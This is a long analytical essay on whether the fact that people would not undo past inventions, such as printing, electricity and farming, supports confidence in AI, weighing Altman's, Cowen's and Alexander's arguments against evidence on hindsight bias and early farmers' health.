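# Does approval of past technologies justify confidence in new ones?

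## The argument that no one would undo past inventions

People often defend a new technology by pointing to old ones. A critic warns that it will destroy jobs or corrupt the young, and a defender replies that critics said the same about the printing press, the power loom and electric light, which nobody would now give up. Newspaper columnists, think tanks and the heads of technology companies all use this reply, at present mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). In this argument from past technologies, the defender infers that a new invention will prove worth it from the fact that hardly anyone would undo earlier disruptive ones. The argument has four steps.

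1. Earlier inventions frightened people, and they did real harm.
2. Hardly anyone today would undo them.
3. The new technology is of the same kind.
4. So the new technology, too, will prove worth the harm it does.

Much of the argument's force comes from the step about fear. Late in the fifteenth century Filippo de Strata, a friar who preferred books copied by hand, pleaded with the Doge of Venice to act against printers. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* quotes him complaining that they "basely flood the market" with lewd books, so cheaply that anyone could own them, and compares him with the academics and teachers who now worry about what chatbots do to their students' ability to think. The Doge ignored him. If people sound the alarm over good inventions about as readily as over bad ones, then alarm doesn't help tell the two apart, and a sensible person judges by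 how inventions have usually turned out. This is the strongest form of the argument, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that new technology is harmless. AI has certainly caused alarm. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, describes American attitudes in recent polling as running mostly from ambivalence to horror.

But this is only a reason to discount alarm in general. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge has specific evidence of danger, and other people's false alarms don't refute it. De Strata's alarm wasn't exactly false either. He complained that cheap print was putting Ovid into the hands of young girls, which was true, though hardly anyone minds now.

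The same examples can refute a sweeping rule, such as that society should stop any machine that destroys a trade. Electric light is a sufficient counterexample, because it destroyed a trade and few people would want to have stopped it. But forecasting how a particular invention will turn out is much harder than refuting such a rule, and the fourth step is a forecast.

### The lamplighter and other versions

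Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, popularised the example of the lamplighter. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his personal site, Altman (2024) wrote that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". Lamplighters lit gas street lamps at dusk, and electric light ended their trade. Altman adds that a lamplighter who could see the present would find its prosperity unimaginable, and that the world a century from now would strike us the same way. He grants that AI will have downsides, as other technologies did, and expects it to change labour markets for both good and ill.

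Altman says people today don't want the lamplighter's job and imagines the lamplighter dazzled, but he doesn't ask whether either would think the benefits of electric light outweighed its harms. His critics have mostly focused on the claim about the job. The blog post *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong* counters that plenty of unhappy workers might like to be lamplighters, and cites a 2014 Deloitte study in which 87.7% of people had no passion for their work. Its author admits to knowing of no research on whether people would want the job. Disliking one's work doesn't imply wanting to light gas lamps, and even people who wanted to light them might not want a world without electricity.

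Altman argued that many of today's jobs would have looked like wastes of time to people a few hundred years ago. A writer at the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective misreads this as calling the lamplighter's job a waste of time. The same writer's sarcasm about how happy lamplighters would be to witness their own extinction is a stronger criticism, because Altman does speak for the lamplighter. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* contains a plainer objection, that unimaginable prosperity already surrounded the lamplighter and he had no access to it.

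The best reply on Altman's behalf comes from MacLean, in *Not Letting AI Master Us*, written for the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He points out that lamplighters found other work in industries that electricity made possible, and that their great-great-grandchildren can go to good schools and don't have to do manual work. This improves on Altman's argument by explaining how the invention that took the lamplighters' jobs also created others. But MacLean leaves open how the lamplighters fared in between, and much of the gain he describes goes to people born long afterwards.

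Other versions appeal to outcomes rather than people's wishes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published one in November, Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), whose headline continues "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". *AI is going to be wonderful*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, argues that people said all the earlier advances would cause mass unemployment, that all of them improved the human condition, and that AI will do so for the same reason. A single invention that people withdrew because it did more harm than good would disprove this claim about all earlier advances, but not a claim about most of them. The columnist also sets aside, "for a moment", the question of whether AI might exterminate us, and attributes that idea to science fiction.

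An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) uses history more evenly. Its author accepts that progress has always brought the disparities in wealth and opportunity that worry people about AI, and sees no reason to expect anything else this time. That seems consistent, since anyone who predicts AI's benefits from its likeness to earlier inventions has to predict its harms the same way.

People who compare AI to past technologies seldom defend the comparison. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, does. It counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Sam Altman supports the comparison less consistently. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*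 (Morris, 2024) reports the forecast in his 2024 essay of systems smarter than people, and it is strange to class such systems with street lighting. A few months later, Altman (2025) placed artificial general intelligence (loosely, a system that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields) in a line running from electricity through the transistor, the computer and the internet. He called it "just another tool" in one sense and, in another, the start of something for which it is hard not to say "this time it's different". The difference he had in mind was the size of the gains. But if AI differs enough from earlier technologies for its benefits to be unprecedented, its harms may be unprecedented too.

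### Four questions in "would you undo it?"

Even for electricity, the argument's easiest case, the question "would you undo it?" combines at least four questions, and a reasonable person can answer them differently.

Nearly everyone would refuse to give up electricity, and rightly, because without it water pumps would stop, food would spoil and hospitals would lose most of what they do. But this refusal reflects dependence as well as merit, since people have arranged whole cities around the grid and forgotten how to live without it. People can sensibly decline to reverse a choice they regret, as when someone who wishes they had not emigrated thirty years ago decides against moving back. Status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever already exists, also makes people less willing to undo past inventions, although it is not needed to explain why they would keep electricity.

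Asking whether we would prefer that nobody had ever invented electricity leaves out the disruption of giving it up, since in that world nobody would have built a life around the grid. Preferring in hindsight that an invention was made is retrospective endorsement, and the argument's second step depends on it. This endorsement is harder to give than it looks because it requires a view of what would have happened if nobody had made or adopted the invention. A world without electricity would not have stayed as it was in 1880. Engineers would have kept improving gas light and steam power, and the talented people who worked on dynamos would have worked on something else. The endorsement of electricity probably holds however that history might have gone, since it is hard to see what would have replaced the telephone or the computer. With a lesser invention, a close substitute may have been only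 a few years away, in which case people would have had most of what they approve of anyway.

A decision to adopt a technology should be judged on what people knew at the time. A city council in the 1880s, deciding whether to let a company string electric wires above the streets, might know that the lamps are bright, that a live wire can kill and that some lamplighters will lose their work. It would know nothing of the computer, or of what a century of burning coal in power stations would do to the climate. How well the councillors decide depends on how they weigh what they know, and later events can't change that, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still driven recklessly. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias makes it easy to confuse whether the decision was justified with whether we prefer that electricity exist.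 One reason to go ahead doesn't depend on hindsight. The councillors can wire a single street, see what happens, and take the wires down again.

Someone could answer every question so far in electricity's favour and still have learned only about electricity. Extending that conclusion to gene editing or AI requires a further premise about how inventions resemble one another. Defenders of the argument tend to pass over this premise quickly because the earlier questions were so easy to answer.

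### Approval as testimony and approval as a track record

Approval can play two roles in the argument, and people who use the argument switch between them without saying so. One role is as evidence. People who have lived with electricity know a great deal about it, so if almost all of them would keep it, that is evidence that it is good. The strength of this evidence depends on who is approving. They may have no idea what the alternative would have been like, and the people harmed by the change may be dead. The invention may also have shaped the tastes by which its users judge it, as cheap print presumably did for readers of Ovid.

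Altman has set out a fairly careful test of this kind. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video, in September 2025, he wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If not, the company would make significant changes, and if those failed it would discontinue the service. This test includes a counterfactual, a time frame and consequences for failure. It leaves out non-users, including people whose likenesses appear in someone else's video. Still, it is far more exacting than the lamplighter passage, where the witness is imaginary and nothing he might say would count against the invention.

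People's testimony about an invention they have lived with, however good, concerns only that invention. Their approval can bear on a new invention only as part of a track record. To use that record, a forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and finds the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in that class. If people came to endorse nearly every disruptive invention in the class, the next one starts with good odds of being endorsed too.

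A forecast based on past inventions depends heavily on which ones are listed. If *s* out of *n* past cases turned out well, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next one will as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a list of ten famous inventions, all of them endorsed, the rule gives 11/12, or about 92%. Now suppose the list omits four inventions that people tried and then abandoned as harmful. With ten successes in fourteen, the rule gives 11/16, or about 69%. Abandoned inventions are easy to forget because the ones that come to mind are those still in use. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group from the members that lasted. A related problem is the observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. An invention that killed everyone who might have compiled the list could never appear on it.

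Adding more entries doesn't fix either fault, or any faults in the testimony. If status quo bias inflates people's approval of whatever they already have, it inflates all ten entries, and a hundred entries would have the same problem. A base rate also counts every case equally, so nine modest gains and one ruinous loss come out as 90% success, even though the loss may outweigh the gains.

The result depends on the choice of reference class. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, also argues from a track record but reaches a very different conclusion, because his class consists of forecasters. By his account, the group that dismissed AI as hype has been wrong for over a decade, while another group, whose predictions sounded insane, has been right and now thinks humanity is heading towards catastrophe. The second group's record is a decent reason to trust it on how AI will develop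 next, but a weaker reason to trust it on whether AI will end in disaster. Defenders of the lamplighter argument can't easily raise this objection, though, because the success of electricity is at least as far removed from the question of how AI will end.

### Which step each case tests

Most of the historical cases bear on the claim that hardly anyone would undo earlier inventions, and on what follows if that is true. The printing press, which the economist Tyler Cowen makes central to an essay on AI, raises the question of whether approval centuries later can justify a decision made without knowing the outcome. Farming raises the question of whose approval counts, because most people now alive would not exist without it. The workers who lost their livelihoods to textile machinery were largely different people from those who later enjoyed cheap cloth, so the harm conceded in the argument's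 first step can be left out of the final judgment. Railways bear on the comparison with what would have happened without the invention, which economic historians have tried to quantify. Social media raises the question of whether use amounts to approval, since some users would prefer that the platforms they visit did not exist.

Any fair sample of past inventions should include leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), which people did undo. Nuclear weapons challenge the claim that people endorse past inventions, as polls on the inventions people wish had never been made suggest. They also raise an observation selection effect, because the people answering are those whom no nuclear war has killed. Societies held back nuclear power, human cloning and, in Japan, guns, so these cases bear on whether a record of inventions that went ahead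 can show that going ahead is wise. Artificial intelligence raises the remaining questions of whether a new technology is of the same kind as its predecessors and whether the forecast that it will prove worth it follows.

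## The printing press and hindsight

Tyler Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, used the printing press to argue for going ahead with AI. He posted his essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that March, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by their country's power and untouched by truly radical technology, and he thinks AI will end that. His reasoning then goes roughly as follows.

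1. The press did immense good, including enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also helped to bring about the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao.
2. Anyone redoing world history would still take it "in a heartbeat".
3. Nobody at the time had any real idea what it would do. The same goes for fire and fossil fuels.
4. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either, so every specific scenario, human extinction included, is unlikely.
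5. The calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
6. "So we should take the plunge."

Cowen takes the harms more seriously than Altman's lamplighter passage does, and he expects AI to bring a lot of bad disruption along with the good. But his confidence in saying "in a heartbeat" comes from knowing how print turned out, which by his own account nobody could have known at the time.

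### What print did, and how long it took

The price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450, about when Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, and 1500, according to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*. But economists have found no effect of print on national productivity or income per head, perhaps because books were such a small part of the economy.

Dittmar looked at cities instead. Printers had set up presses in 205 European cities by 1500, and over the next century cities with early presses grew by about 20 percentage points more than cities without. They had shown no clear lead before. Still, printers may have gone to cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Casting good metal type took a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, and for decades hardly anyone knew it except Gutenberg's associates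 and the people they trained. Cities near Mainz therefore tended to get presses early for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Using only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz predicts, Dittmar estimates that an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the century. That estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 1 point to more than 200. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg yields no significant effect, which is some reassurance.

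Most of the gain went to ports. Among the cities that Dittmar could follow from 1300 to 1800, those without a port gained little from an early press, and only 16 ports had an early press. Towns also had more deaths than births and grew by drawing in migrants, so some of a print city's growth may have been another place's loss. In the raw figures, print cities' lead shrinks from 20 points in 1600 to 7 by 1800, but it shrinks much less once Dittmar adjusts for city size and other differences. What the presses printed seems to have mattered too. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) linked city growth to books that taught business skills, and Protestant books to changes in local institutions.

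None of this tests Cowen's larger claim about the scientific and industrial revolutions, which may well be right. But the industrial revolution came more than three centuries after Gutenberg, so nobody who welcomed a press in 1480 lived to benefit from it.

The wars came sooner. Martin Luther began his attack on Church practices in 1517, pamphlets made him the first best-selling author, and historians argue that the Reformation could not have spread as it did without the press. In the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648, which Dittmar describes as a religious conflict, parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their population and the output of German presses fell by about 80%. German cities with early presses grew less between 1500 and 1800 than those without them. Dittmar does not treat the wars as unrelated to printing, since print had helped spread the religious conflict. Germans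 asked in 1648 whether they would accept the printing press again might have hesitated.

Print does not deserve all the blame for this. The Hussites of Bohemia fought Catholic armies from 1419 to 1434 over ideas that had spread in handwritten copies. It would also be unfair to credit print with everything good that followed. Inventors in Avignon and Haarlem were working on printing at about the same time as Gutenberg, so without him Europe would probably have had a press within a few decades, and stopping him might only have changed when print arrived.

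### What people feared, and the Ottoman ban

Few people feared printing at first. In a column on his research, Dittmar reports that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist it, so Filippo de Strata, the friar who complained to the Doge, seems to have been unusual. Dittmar also quotes Werner Rolewinck, who in 1474 called printing "the art of arts, the science of sciences" and said it was opening up a hidden store of knowledge to all the nations of the world. Rolewinck didn't foresee Luther, but his forecast was pretty good, so Cowen's claim that no one had any real idea of what printing would bring is too strong.

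In an older alarm, Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make learners forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the substance. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, treat his warning as the first in a series of false alarms that continues through print and the telephone to the internet. They take this record as a reason to discount new alarms, though not to dismiss them. But nobody measured Athenians' memories before and after they adopted writing, and Socrates may have been correct that people would memorise less. Like de Strata, he may have been wrong only about how much that mattered. Counting him as simply wrong makes alarms look less reliable than they are.

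Popular history also includes the story that the Ottoman sultans banned printing, to the relief of clerics and scribes who feared for their positions, and that the empire fell behind. If true, this would be valuable evidence, because it would be the closest available example of a world without the press.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the surviving sources don't support the story that two sultans banned printing. She found that the rumour began in early modern Europe, that nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and that twentieth-century historians made it standard. She argues that Europeans had wanted an explanation for what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. Cowen's own blog, Marginal Revolution, carried her summary in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), within weeks of his essay.

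The part about fearful clerics is also poorly supported. İbrahim Müteferrika opened the first Muslim-run press in Istanbul in 1727. According to Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023), a ruling by the empire's chief religious authority assigned three judges to check the books for errors and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading. Religious scholars and calligraphers later did much of the work at the state's Imperial Press. The sultan was also enthusiastic, and his 1727 decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, by Ayalon's count in *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

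The ruling of 1727 did exclude books on Islamic law, theology, Quranic commentary and the sayings of the Prophet. Printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, and the delay still needs explaining. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists the reasons people have offered, including sultans' decrees, opposition from scribes, the difficulty of printing Arabic and a lack of buyers. If the reason was a lack of buyers, the Ottoman lands can't show what Europe would have been like without print, because they lacked the demand that made European presses profitable. Schwartz also objects that historians who ask why the Ottomans failed to print are assuming that print would have transformed Ottoman society because they believe it transformed Europe.

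### Fischhoff's experiment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it had been. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff's 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003, describes giving students a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups.

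These are the average probabilities that students gave to each outcome of the Gurkha war, with about 20 students in a group.

| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

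In all 24 such comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students rated the reported outcome as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also interpreted the evidence to fit that outcome. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to British officers having learned caution from early defeats than students who believed that the Gurkhas had won. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. He called the effect "creeping determinism".

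The effect isn't enormous. Only about 2% of the students who read an outcome called it certain, and most thought things could have gone differently.

Its record in replications is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The same team replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that effect as 0.40. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect, 0.12, when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), also included a measure of depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same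 words, so the two may describe the same data.

The case for hindsight bias doesn't rest on this one design, though. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl count more than 150 articles and chapters on it and two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given case is uncertain, so it would be a stretch to apply a figure from the Gurkha war study to five centuries of print.

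Cowen largely avoids the plain form of hindsight bias, since he insists that nobody saw the effects of print coming. The bias better describes people who laugh at de Strata for missing what they think was obvious. Cowen is more at risk of outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, with only 20 participants in their first experiment. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

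### What a careful person could have believed in 1480

In 1480, an honest adviser to the Doge of Venice could have seen that books were getting cheaper. She could also have seen who would gain and how, because two years earlier a printer in nearby Treviso had published an arithmetic book for young merchants, the first known printed mathematics text. She could have expected lewd books, and guessed from the Hussites that cheap books would help spread heresy and that heresy could lead to war. She couldn't have known about Luther, who was born in 1483.

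I think she should have let the printers work, but "in a heartbeat" is not part of my reason. The benefits were close and visible. The harms were of a familiar kind, because people had lived with books for thousands of years and knew roughly what bad ones could do. Presses were also few and easy to find, since a printer's equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and a city that regretted a press could close it. But printers elsewhere could reprint whatever one city suppressed, and once presses were everywhere, no single ruler could have undone the invention.

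Her decision would have been just as reasonable if the wars had been twice as bad or the industrial revolution had never happened. It does depend on some short-term foresight, which Cowen accepts that people can have.

His essay needs more than that, and it is hard to see where he gets it. If no one could have foreseen the long-run effects of print, Europe's good result is no evidence that anyone had good grounds to expect it.

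Cowen could reply that he is reasoning from many inventions rather than one. A casino can't predict a single spin of the wheel, but it can predict its takings for the year, and perhaps radical inventions are likewise unpredictable one at a time but good on the whole. This would also explain how he can call the future unforeseeable and still expect AI to do considerably more good than harm. But a casino's prediction relies on thousands of spins of the same wheel. Cowen offers print, fire and fossil fuels, all of which people kept, and a longer list would have to include cases such as leaded petrol, where the people who raised the alarm were right.

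### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He describes the fallacy as moving from "we have no idea how this will go" to "it'll be fine". He says he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case. He tries three and tests them by imagining that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

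The most promising version of the argument relies on base rates. Things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and Alexander thinks nobody has one for machines more intelligent than people. Someone could get a rate of about 0% by claiming that none of about a hundred major inventions since farming has wiped out humanity, or about 100% by claiming that about a dozen times a more intelligent human species has arisen and wiped out its predecessor. Palaeontologists may dispute the second count, but Alexander's complaint is that Cowen gives no reason to prefer the first.

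Another version of the argument is that there are so many possible futures that each is unlikely, including the one where everybody dies. Cowen does write that all the possibilities are distant. Alexander answers that anyone can make an alien starship look safe this way, by listing enough things the aliens might want. Dividing the harmless outcomes more finely doesn't lower the probability of disaster. This seems to me to refute that part of the essay. There can also be many routes to disaster, each improbable, whose combined probability is not small.

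The last version treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares this to doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, took "no evidence" of spread between humans as a reason to relax. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and complains that Cowen gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether "distant possibility" means 1% or 33%.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%. That number depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, which is the fault he has just found in Cowen. Such a person would give extinction one half if the options are extinction or no extinction, but one third if they are extinction, stagnation or prosperity. So ignorance doesn't support alarm any more than calm, and Alexander's own 33% has to depend on his reasons for thinking AI dangerous, as he would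 presumably agree.

### Whether standing still is an option

I think the best defence of Cowen is that he never argued that AI is safe. He raises the objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that the world is leaving its stasis whatever anyone does about AI, so the uncertainty is coming anyway and the useful question is whether we gain something in return.

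This can be made fairly precise. Let *K* be the expected value of the effects that people can foresee and *U* the expected value of the rest. Going ahead beats holding back if

*K*(go) + *U*(go) > *K*(hold) + *U*(hold).

If people really know nothing about the unforeseeable effects on either side, they have no reason to think that *U*(go) is larger or smaller than *U*(hold). The two cancel, so the choice depends on the visible benefits. This argument is valid, avoids the fallacy that Alexander describes, and fits the adviser of 1480 quite well.

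The argument works only if the worriers have nothing to put in *K*. They believe they do, because they have specific reasons why building machines more capable than people could end badly. Cowen responds that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people get gloomier the longer they talk about the future. That is a fair reason to give such arguments less weight, though not to dismiss them entirely. It also helps correct for hindsight, since the past looks tidier than it was and the future may look more doomed than it is. But Cowen supports his own side with medium-term predictions, for instance that AI could prolong American dominance and help with other existential risks, even though he says nobody is good at that kind of prediction.

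Even if stasis is ending, it also doesn't follow that we should "take the plunge". A passenger who has to fly eventually can still ask for a mechanic to check the plane first. Cowen answers that waiting would give China the lead and that international cooperation isn't available. This may be true, but it is a claim about the politics of the 2020s, and the printing press is not evidence for it. He doesn't oppose safety work and says he has funded some.

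He has another argument that fits print much better. According to the summary he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he told the economist Russ Roberts that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In 1480 the power to hold print back would have belonged to princes and the Church, who had the most to lose from Luther. Even an adviser who expected religious war might have hesitated to give them that power.

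The Ottoman ruling of 1727 allowed Müteferrika to print, with scholars checking his work, but excluded religious books. This spared the authorities some arguments about doctrine, and readers who wanted those books had to keep paying for handwritten copies.

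## Farming: approval by people who exist because of it

People in the Middle East began to grow crops about 12,000 years ago, and people elsewhere later did the same, some of them independently. Archaeologists have found a good deal of evidence that early farmers lived worse than the foragers before them, who hunted animals and gathered wild plants. So although farming now feeds nearly everyone, it is not an easy case for the argument from past technologies. In a 1987 Discover magazine article, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, Jared Diamond called farming a catastrophe "from which we have never recovered".

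The largest benefits of print took about three centuries to arrive. If Diamond is even roughly right, farming made most people's lives worse for several thousand years. Yet hardly anyone would undo it now, partly because the only people we can ask are those who exist because of it.

### Height and health

Diamond's evidence comes mostly from skeletons. Men in Greece and Turkey averaged 5 feet 9 inches towards the end of the ice ages but only 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC, after farming had arrived, and women shrank from 5 feet 5 to 5 feet. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists excavated some 800 skeletons from before and after the local people adopted intensive maize farming, around AD 1150. The farmers had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects from childhood malnutrition, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infectious disease. George Armelagos,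 one of the researchers, put life expectancy at birth at about 26 years before the change and 19 after it. Diamond blames a diet of a few starchy crops, hunger when a crop failed, and crowding, which spread disease.

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the drop in height, with exceptions. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, but also mentions regions where height held steady or rose. Men in South Asia may have become about 9 cm shorter, according to an estimate in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* (2019). *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) summarises earlier work that found that the frequency of enamel defects along the Nile rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began.

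Height depends heavily on genes, though, and Europe's population changed greatly as farming spread. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) reports that European foragers were genetically tall, so some of the drop would have happened even if the farmers had eaten just as well. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They used bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare each person's height with the height their genes predicted. Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. When the team also corrected for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.12). Both figures are uncertain, because the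 team had only 23 foragers and the genetic scores explained just 8% of the variation in height. The way early European farmers lived probably did make them shorter, but by much less than the six inches Diamond gives for Greek and Turkish men.

Shorter people don't necessarily live worse lives. In the central Mediterranean, births came closer together and the population grew while bodies got smaller, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that farmers' bodies diverted energy from growth to reproduction. The lesions are stronger evidence of harm. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, found that the lesions predict markers of immune function in adults. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and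 Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and describe a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

Foragers had hard lives too. Diamond mentions a Kalahari forager who, when asked why he hadn't taken up farming, replied that there were plenty of mongongo nuts in the world. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people who wouldn't exist* (Freethought Blogs, 2016), objects that surviving adults can talk cheerfully about nuts but "the dead don't speak", and many forager children died. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* (2026) puts forager life expectancy at 20 to 40 years. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* raises doubt about whether foragers suffered less murder, rape and enslavement than farmers. Early farmers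 probably had worse health than foragers in most places, but it is less certain that their lives as a whole were worse, because archaeological remains can't show how safe or happy people felt.

### Whether farming was less work

One could reply that foragers would never have taken up farming unless it made life easier. Early farmers' poor health doesn't refute this, because people who live close to one another and to their animals may simply catch more diseases, as the economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011). *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) therefore estimates how much food an hour of work brought in.

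Nobody recorded the first farmers' working hours, so Bowles used data on recent foragers and on recent farmers who worked with hand tools where land was plentiful. For each group he divided the calories people could eat by all the hours it took to get them. Farmers' hours included husking, grinding, and growing grain that rotted in storage or went back into the ground as seed. Farming yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662, a ratio of 0.63. The ratio fell to 0.58 when Bowles allowed for the wait for the harvest and the greater risk of relying on a couple of crops instead of many wild species.

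These figures are rough, and the returns to foraging varied widely from group to group. But most of the likely errors favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better grain than the first farmers, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers didn't want. Among the Agta, forager-farmers in the Philippines, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure, according to a study cited in *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024).

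Bowles can still explain why people began to farm. A family that plants a small plot gives up only its least rewarding foraging, so a little farming can be worthwhile even if living off farming isn't. He thinks farming then spread because settled mothers could raise more children than mothers who had to move camp, and because stored grain attracted raiders, which gave farmers a reason to arm themselves. Diamond writes that "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter", and he thinks farmers killed or drove off the bands that kept foraging. If this is right, the spread of farming isn't evidence that people at the time preferred it.

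### Average welfare and the number of lives

Diamond and Myers disagree partly because they count different things. Mark Cohen, an anthropologist whom Diamond quotes, says that foragers who took up farming "traded quality for quantity". By Diamond's figures, foragers rarely numbered more than one person per ten square miles, and farmers averaged about 100 times that. Myers rightly calls this an evolutionary success story, but a larger population doesn't show that people lived better.

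Total welfare is the number of people times their average welfare, where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Someone who cares about total welfare will prefer farming unless it cut average welfare to less than a hundredth of what foragers had. She could accept everything Diamond says about bones and still think farming was a triumph. Someone who cares about average welfare will think farming was a mistake for as long as the average stayed below that of foragers.

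Both views have well-known problems. If only total wellbeing matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If only average wellbeing matters, adding a happy person makes the world worse whenever she is even slightly less happy than average. People who say they would keep farming are rarely choosing between these views.

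### Owing one's existence to farming

At one person per ten square miles, all the land on Earth would support fewer than six million people. More than eight billion are alive now, so almost everyone owes their existence to farming, which is the point of Myers's title.

Parfit gave a further reason in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Anything that changes who meets whom, or when, soon changes who is born. Parfit asks how many of his readers would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Farming has been changing who is born for thousands of years, so for farming the answer must be none, and the few million people in a world that never farmed would be different people from us.

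This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a choice gives later generations hard but bearable lives, when another choice would have led to different people with better lives. It looks like a bad choice, but the people with the hard lives would not have existed otherwise, so it is difficult to say whom it harmed. The problem also affects Diamond's claim that "most people became worse off". He can't mean that a farmer in 5000 BC would have been healthier as a forager, because without farming that farmer would never have been born. Parfit proposed comparing the people in one outcome with the different people in the other. If both outcomes have the same number of people, the better outcome is the one whose people live better. But farming increased the population a hundredfold, and Parfit admitted in the same book that he had no satisfactory principle for cases where the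 numbers differ.

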